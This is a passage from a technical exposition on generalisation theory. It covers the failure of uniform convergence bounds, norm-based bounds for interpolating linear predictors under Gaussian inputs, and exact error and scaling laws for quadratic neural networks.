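The classifier gets every training example right and only about one new example in 25,000 wrong, but it gets every reversed training example wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise distribution is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of samples, but excluding a quarter still leaves at least half of the probability on samples whose reversed versions also remain. The class then contains a classifier with a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on one of the remaining samples, so any such bound on the absolute difference between training and test error must be close to 1.

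The margin bound for linear functions fails here too. The weights have norm $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have norm 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the complexity term is about 1.9 for every $n$.

Nagarajan and Kolter reproduced the effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples $n$ grew from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training points.

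They also measured how existing bounds change with sample size $n$, using five-layer networks of width 1,024 trained on MNIST with a batch size of 1. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialisation grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' operator norms grew like $n$. As a result, two published bounds grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, going from 10,000 to 60,000 examples would halve the error but more than triple the bounds. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

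The theorem doesn't rule out every bound of this kind, though a later forum post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, treats it as if it did. It concerns two-sided bounds, and it relies on a classifier with low test error but high error on a sample it was not trained on, which is harmless in practice. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, although they know of no purely one-sided technique. They also leave open whether uniform convergence can work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

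Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro extend the argument to regression. If a function is trained with the signs of the junk features reversed, its predictions differ from the original labels by about twice the noise, so its error on the original sample is about $4\sigma^2$. Its test error is about $\sigma^2$, so any two-sided guarantee must allow a gap of at least about $3\sigma^2$.

### Bounding only the interpolators

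The problematic functions in these examples have a large error on the sample, so Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro keep only the weight vectors in the ball that fit the sample exactly. This class depends on the data, but learning theorists have long used bounds over such classes for noiseless problems.

In the junk example, let $\hat w$ be the shortest interpolator. The largest test error among interpolators of norm at most $B$ is

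$$L(\hat w)+\kappa\,(B^2-\|\hat w\|^2)$$

plus a remainder that vanishes when $\hat w$ predicts nearly optimally. Here $\kappa$ is the largest variance of the inputs in any direction orthogonal to all the training inputs, and it is close to $\lambda/n$. With $B=\alpha\|\hat w\|$, the formula tends to $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. An interpolator 10% longer than necessary has an error of at most about $1.21\sigma^2$, so training need not find the shortest one exactly.

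Koehler and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They split $\Sigma$ into $\Sigma_1$, which contains a few strong directions, and $\Sigma_2$, which contains the long tail. Draw a Gaussian vector $h$ with covariance $\Sigma_2$. For a set $K$ of weight vectors, the Gaussian width is

$$W=\mathbb E_h\sup_{w\in K}|w^\top h|.$$

Since a signed sum of $n$ Gaussian inputs has the same distribution as $\sqrt n$ times one input, $W/\sqrt n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions on the tail, provided $K$ is symmetric about zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interpolator in $K$ satisfies

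$$L(w)\le\frac{1+\beta}n\Big[W+\big(r+\|\Sigma_2^{1/2}w^*\|\big)\sqrt{2\ln(32/\delta)}\Big]^2,$$

where $r$ is the largest value of $\|\Sigma_2^{1/2}w\|$ in $K$. For a ball of radius $B$, the main term is $B^2\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_2)/n$, the square of the Rademacher complexity on the tail. The strong directions enter only through

$$\beta=C_1\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}+\sqrt{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_1)}}{\sqrt n},\qquad C_1\le66.$$

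In the junk example, the main term is 1.02 when the 20 signal coordinates are in $\Sigma_1$ and 1.22 without the split. The term with $r$ adds less than 0.01.

The proof replaces the random data matrix with two random vectors. Let $u=\Sigma^{1/2}(w-w^*)$, so that the test error is $\sigma^2+\|u\|^2$. Interpolation means $Zu=\xi$, where $Z$ is a matrix of independent standard normal entries and $\xi$ is the vector of noise values. The Gaussian minimax theorem, a comparison result by Yehoram Gordon, lets us bound the largest $\|u\|$ under a simpler constraint,

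$$\big\|\,\|u\|\,G-\xi\,\big\|\le H^\top u,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are standard Gaussian vectors with $n$ and $d$ entries. The vectors $G$ and $\xi$ are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths of about $n$ and $n\sigma^2$. Squaring the constraint therefore gives $n(\|u\|^2+\sigma^2)\le(H^\top u)^2$, approximately. The left side is $n$ times the test error, and the width controls the right side.

It remains to find how large the ball must be to contain an interpolator. Koehler and colleagues show that $B=\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_2)}$ is enough, apart from a factor that tends to 1. Combining this with the previous bound gives

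$$L(\hat w)\lesssim\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_2)}n}\Big)^2,$$

again up to a factor that tends to 1. The test error approaches $\sigma^2$ if the second term vanishes, the number of strong directions is much smaller than $n$, and $\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_2)^2/\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_2^2)$, a version of the effective rank, is much larger than $n$.

### Why the constant has to be 1

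A bound that is too large by a factor of 2 would be useless here, though it is good enough for most purposes. The main term $B^2\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma_2)/n$ already equals about $\sigma^2$, the error that no predictor can avoid. Doubling it in the example gives 2, the error of always predicting zero, so we could not conclude from the bound that the model had learned anything.

Existing bounds were far less accurate than this. A 2010 result by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari has the right form, but its proof gives a leading factor of $200{,}000\ln^3n$, which is about 156 million for $n=10{,}000$. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro quote a 2019 talk in which Mikhail Belkin said that no uniform bounds had constants tight enough for interpolation, and that there was "no reason they should exist".

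The factor in Koehler and colleagues' theorem approaches 1 only for very large samples. The theorem requires $\beta\le1$. If $C_1$ is 66, meeting this condition with twenty strong directions and $\delta=0.05$ takes about 168,000 examples, and reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 takes about 17 million. The theorem explains why interpolation can be harmless, but it gives no numerical guarantee for the 10,000 examples above.

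### What the Gaussian assumption costs

Gordon's theorem applies only to Gaussian matrices. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where the Gaussian bound fails for other inputs with the same covariance, although many results in high-dimensional statistics do extend to such inputs. The paper multiplies the whole Gaussian tail of each input by $1+|x_1|$, where $x_1$ is a standard normal signal coordinate. The tail stays uncorrelated with $x_1$, but its length now depends on $x_1$. For labels $y=(1+|x_1|)^2$, the Gaussian formula would bound the test error of the shortest interpolator by about 12.9. Even the best linear function has an error of 19.6, so the formula does not hold for these inputs. A valid bound exists for a weighted error that divides each squared difference by $(1+|x_1|)^2$.

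Much of the theory for the shortest interpolator still holds when the coordinates are independent. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) shows that, for any independent coordinates and noise with tails about as light as a Gaussian's, the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm can predict nearly optimally for every $p>1$. For the Euclidean norm, the paper recovers the known conditions. The number of junk coordinates required grows quickly as $p$ approaches 1. Ignoring logarithms, it must be much larger than $n^{p^*/2}$ for $p<2$, which for $n=10{,}000$ is $10^8$ at $p=4/3$ and $10^{22}$ at $p=1.1$. The results cover only the interpolator with the smallest norm, not all those with nearly the smallest norm.

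At $p=1$, consistency can depend on the Gaussian assumption. Koehler and colleagues prove that the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is consistent for Gaussian junk coordinates if their number grows faster than exponentially in $n$. Barzilai and Shamir replace these coordinates with random signs of the same variance and construct a noise distribution for which the excess error is at least $\sigma^2\ln(n)/9$, with probability at least $1/5$. This lower bound grows with $n$ and is about $\sigma^2$ for 10,000 examples.

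The reason is that the $\ell_1$ norm needed to fit the residuals with the junk coordinates depends on how those coordinates are distributed. When there are exponentially many random-sign coordinates, every sign pattern occurs on the sample, and the smallest such norm is proportional to the largest absolute residual. For Gaussian coordinates, it is proportional to the Euclidean length of the residual vector. Minimising the norm therefore amounts to least squares on the signal in the Gaussian case. With random signs, it minimises the largest absolute residual, so a few extreme noise values can determine the fit.

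### From linear regression to quadratic problems

Zhou and colleagues extend the Gaussian theory to other losses. If the square root of the loss is $\sqrt H$-Lipschitz in the prediction, then all weight vectors satisfy, approximately,

$$\sqrt{L(w)}\le\sqrt{\hat L(w)}+\sqrt H\,R,$$

where $R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the part of the class that is unrelated to the labels. For squared error, the square root is $|w^\top x-y|$ and $H=1$. At zero training error, this is the bound for interpolators again, but it also covers training that stops earlier. A training error of 0.04 and a complexity of 0.3 give a test error of at most about $(0.2+0.3)^2=0.25$.

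The inputs must still be Gaussian, but the labels can depend on a few directions of the input in almost any way. This includes phase retrieval, the problem of finding a vector $w$ from absolute values $y=|w^\top x|$. Since $y^2=x^\top ww^\top x$, phase retrieval is the same as learning a network with one hidden unit and the activation $z^2$.

The square root of the loss $(|w^\top x|-y)^2$ is 1-Lipschitz, so the bound applies. Finding a short interpolator for noisy labels reduces to linear regression on the errors of the best weight vector $w^\sharp$ if the interpolator keeps the sign of each $w^{\sharp\top}x_i$. The tail of the inputs can fit these errors with the same extra norm as before. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the shortest interpolator approaches the smallest possible error under the same conditions as in linear regression, but it can be hard to compute. The choice of loss also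 matters, because the square root of $((w^\top x)^2-y^2)^2$ is not Lipschitz.

Zhou and colleagues also treat matrix sensing, in which each label is the inner product of an unknown $d_1\times d_2$ matrix with a Gaussian matrix, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the unknown matrix has rank $r$, the interpolator with the smallest nuclear norm recovers it when $n$ is much larger than $r(d_1+d_2)$ and much smaller than $d_1d_2$, and one side of the matrix is much longer than the other. The last condition comes from the constant in the error bound. Fitting the noise needs a nuclear norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{n/d_2}$, where $d_2$ is the longer side, and a nuclear-norm ball of radius $B$ has Gaussian width about $B(\sqrt{d_1}+\sqrt{d_2})$. The resulting bound is $(1+\sqrt{d_1/d_2})^2\sigma^2$, which is close to $\sigma^2$ when $d_2$ is much larger than $d_1$ but is $4\sigma^2$ for a square matrix.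 They say the condition may be unnecessary.

### The exact error of wide quadratic networks

Quadratic networks also lead to a matrix problem, but with a square matrix. For these, Erba and colleagues calculate the error itself. Inputs are standard Gaussian, and a network with $m^*$ hidden units generates the labels, possibly with added noise of variance $\Delta$. A second network with $m$ units learns from them by minimising the squared error plus weight decay. Both networks use squared activations with their means subtracted, so each function has the form

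$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt d}\big\langle M,\,xx^\top-I\big\rangle,\qquad M=\frac{W^\top W}{\sqrt{md}}.$$

Weight decay again penalises the nuclear norm of $M$. The calculation holds in the limit where $m$ and $m^*$ grow in proportion to $d$, and $n$ in proportion to $d^2$.

Their Theorem 1 reduces the problem to two equations in two unknowns. One unknown, $\delta$, is the size of the effective noise in the learned matrix, and the other helps set a threshold. The eigenvalues of the learned matrix are those of the sum of the target matrix and a random symmetric matrix of size $\delta$, reduced by the threshold and set to zero where negative. Half the mean squared difference between the learned and target functions is $2n\delta^2/d^2-\Delta/2$. These equations imply the independence of width for $m\ge d$ mentioned earlier, which also holds for narrower networks with enough units to represent this solution.

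To derive the equations, Erba and colleagues replace each matrix $xx^\top-I$ with a Gaussian random matrix, which leaves the limiting error unchanged. They then analyse an iterative algorithm whose fixed point is the minimum of the penalised loss.

Several thresholds follow for noiseless labels and a penalty close to zero. The table gives them for random target weights, $d=1{,}000$ and $m^*=50$.

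| Event | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| The solution with the smallest norm becomes exactly right | 92,000 |
| The network can no longer fit labels of pure noise | 250,000 |
| Only one matrix $M$ fits the true labels | 274,000 |
| The examples equal the free entries of $M$ | 500,500 |

With between 92,000 and 250,000 examples, the network could fit pure noise, so a uniform bound over everything it can represent would be useless. Many different matrices also fit the true labels, but weight decay selects the correct one, and the test error is zero. The small norm is therefore essential, because an exact fit alone does not determine the matrix.

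The predictions agree closely with simulations. Gradient descent at $d=300$ and $m^*/d=0.2$ reproduced the predicted test error over 16 random data sets, even where the error was very small. With noisy labels, a convex solver matched the theory at dimensions as low as 50.

### The nuclear-norm bound next to the exact error

If $m^*$ is much smaller than $d$, the exact error has a simple formula. Let $t=n/(m^*d)$, the number of examples divided by the number of weights in the target network. With noiseless labels and a vanishing penalty, the mean squared error is

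$$\begin{cases}2&t\le\frac12,\\[2pt]\frac49\,t\,\big(4-\sqrt{6t-2}\big)^2&\frac12\le t\le3,\\[2pt]0&t\ge3.\end{cases}$$

The value 2 is the error of always predicting zero. Exact recovery takes $3m^*d$ examples, a number proportional to $d$ for a fixed target width.

The nuclear-norm bound gives the same dependence on $m^*$ and $d$. The target matrix has nuclear norm about $\sqrt{m^*d}$, and by the operator-norm argument, the class of matrices with at most this norm has complexity about $2\sqrt{m^*d/n}=2/\sqrt t$. Because the absolute error is a 1-Lipschitz loss, the bound on its gap is twice this complexity. The table also includes the squared complexity, which would bound the squared error of interpolators if Koehler and colleagues' theorem extended to these features.

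| $t=n/(m^*d)$ | Exact squared error | Squared complexity, $4/t$ | Bound on absolute error, $4/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

Always predicting zero gives a mean absolute error of 1.13, and the standard bound still guarantees no better than that when the true error reaches zero. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes more than 500 times as many examples as exact recovery. Du and Lee's bound has the same order once the scale of the outputs is fixed, so the norm approach correctly predicts which targets are easier to learn but greatly overstates how many examples are needed to learn them.

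Part of the difference comes from the noiseless labels. With noise, the exact squared error falls like $3\Delta/t$ for large $t$ and never reaches zero. The squared complexity also falls like $1/t$.

### Scaling laws for narrower networks

When $m<d$, the width limits the rank of $M$ and the problem is no longer convex. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) predicts the error in this case for noisy labels and a target whose $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma>1/2$. A larger $\gamma$ means fewer directions matter.

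With weak weight decay and $n$ between $d$ and $d^2$, the excess error goes through four stages as the width increases. The formulas ignore constants.

| Width $m$ | Excess error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $(n/d)^{1/(2\gamma)}$ | $m^{-(2\gamma-1)}$ | Target directions that the network cannot represent |
| From there to $n/d$ | $md/n$ | Fitted noise |
| Above $n/d$ | $n/(md)$ | Fitted noise, which shrinks as the width grows |
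| Very wide | Independent of $m$ | Noise and unlearned directions |

In the second stage, the error follows a parameter-counting rule and is of order $p/n$, where $p=md$ is the number of weights in the network. At $m=n/d$, the network starts to fit the training labels exactly. Beyond this point the rule fails, and the error falls again.

The best width balances the first two stages and gives an error of order $(d/n)^{1-1/(2\gamma)}$, the best rate any method can achieve. For $\gamma=1.25$, $d=400$ and $n=160{,}000$, the best width is about 11 hidden units and the error is near 0.03, ignoring constants. A very wide network with little weight decay would have an error of order 1 at this sample size, which is close to its interpolation threshold. But with fewer than about $d^{1.4}$ examples, the wide network would reach the same rate as the best narrow one.

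Tuning the weight decay gives a wide network the optimal rate at every sample size above order $d$. Training a wide network with weak weight decay and then keeping only the largest eigenvalues of $M$ also gives the optimal rate if $n$ is below $d^{1+2\gamma}$. Limited width, weight decay and pruning can therefore replace one another, at least in terms of the rate. With fewer than order $d$ examples, the predicted solution sets all the weights to zero.

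These results are less secure than those for wide networks. Girardin and colleagues derive them with methods from statistical physics and extend the equations beyond the limit in which they were first obtained, so the results for $m<d$ are unproven predictions. Simulations at $d=400$ agree with them even for a single hidden unit.

For $\gamma>1$, the nuclear norm of the target is at most a constant times $\sqrt d$, so the nuclear-norm bound gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ at every width. The exponent of $d/n$ in the optimal rate approaches $1/2$ as $\gamma$ falls to 1, is 0.6 at $\gamma=1.25$, and approaches 1 for targets with very few important directions. The bound is therefore further from the optimal rate when the target's eigenvalues decay faster.
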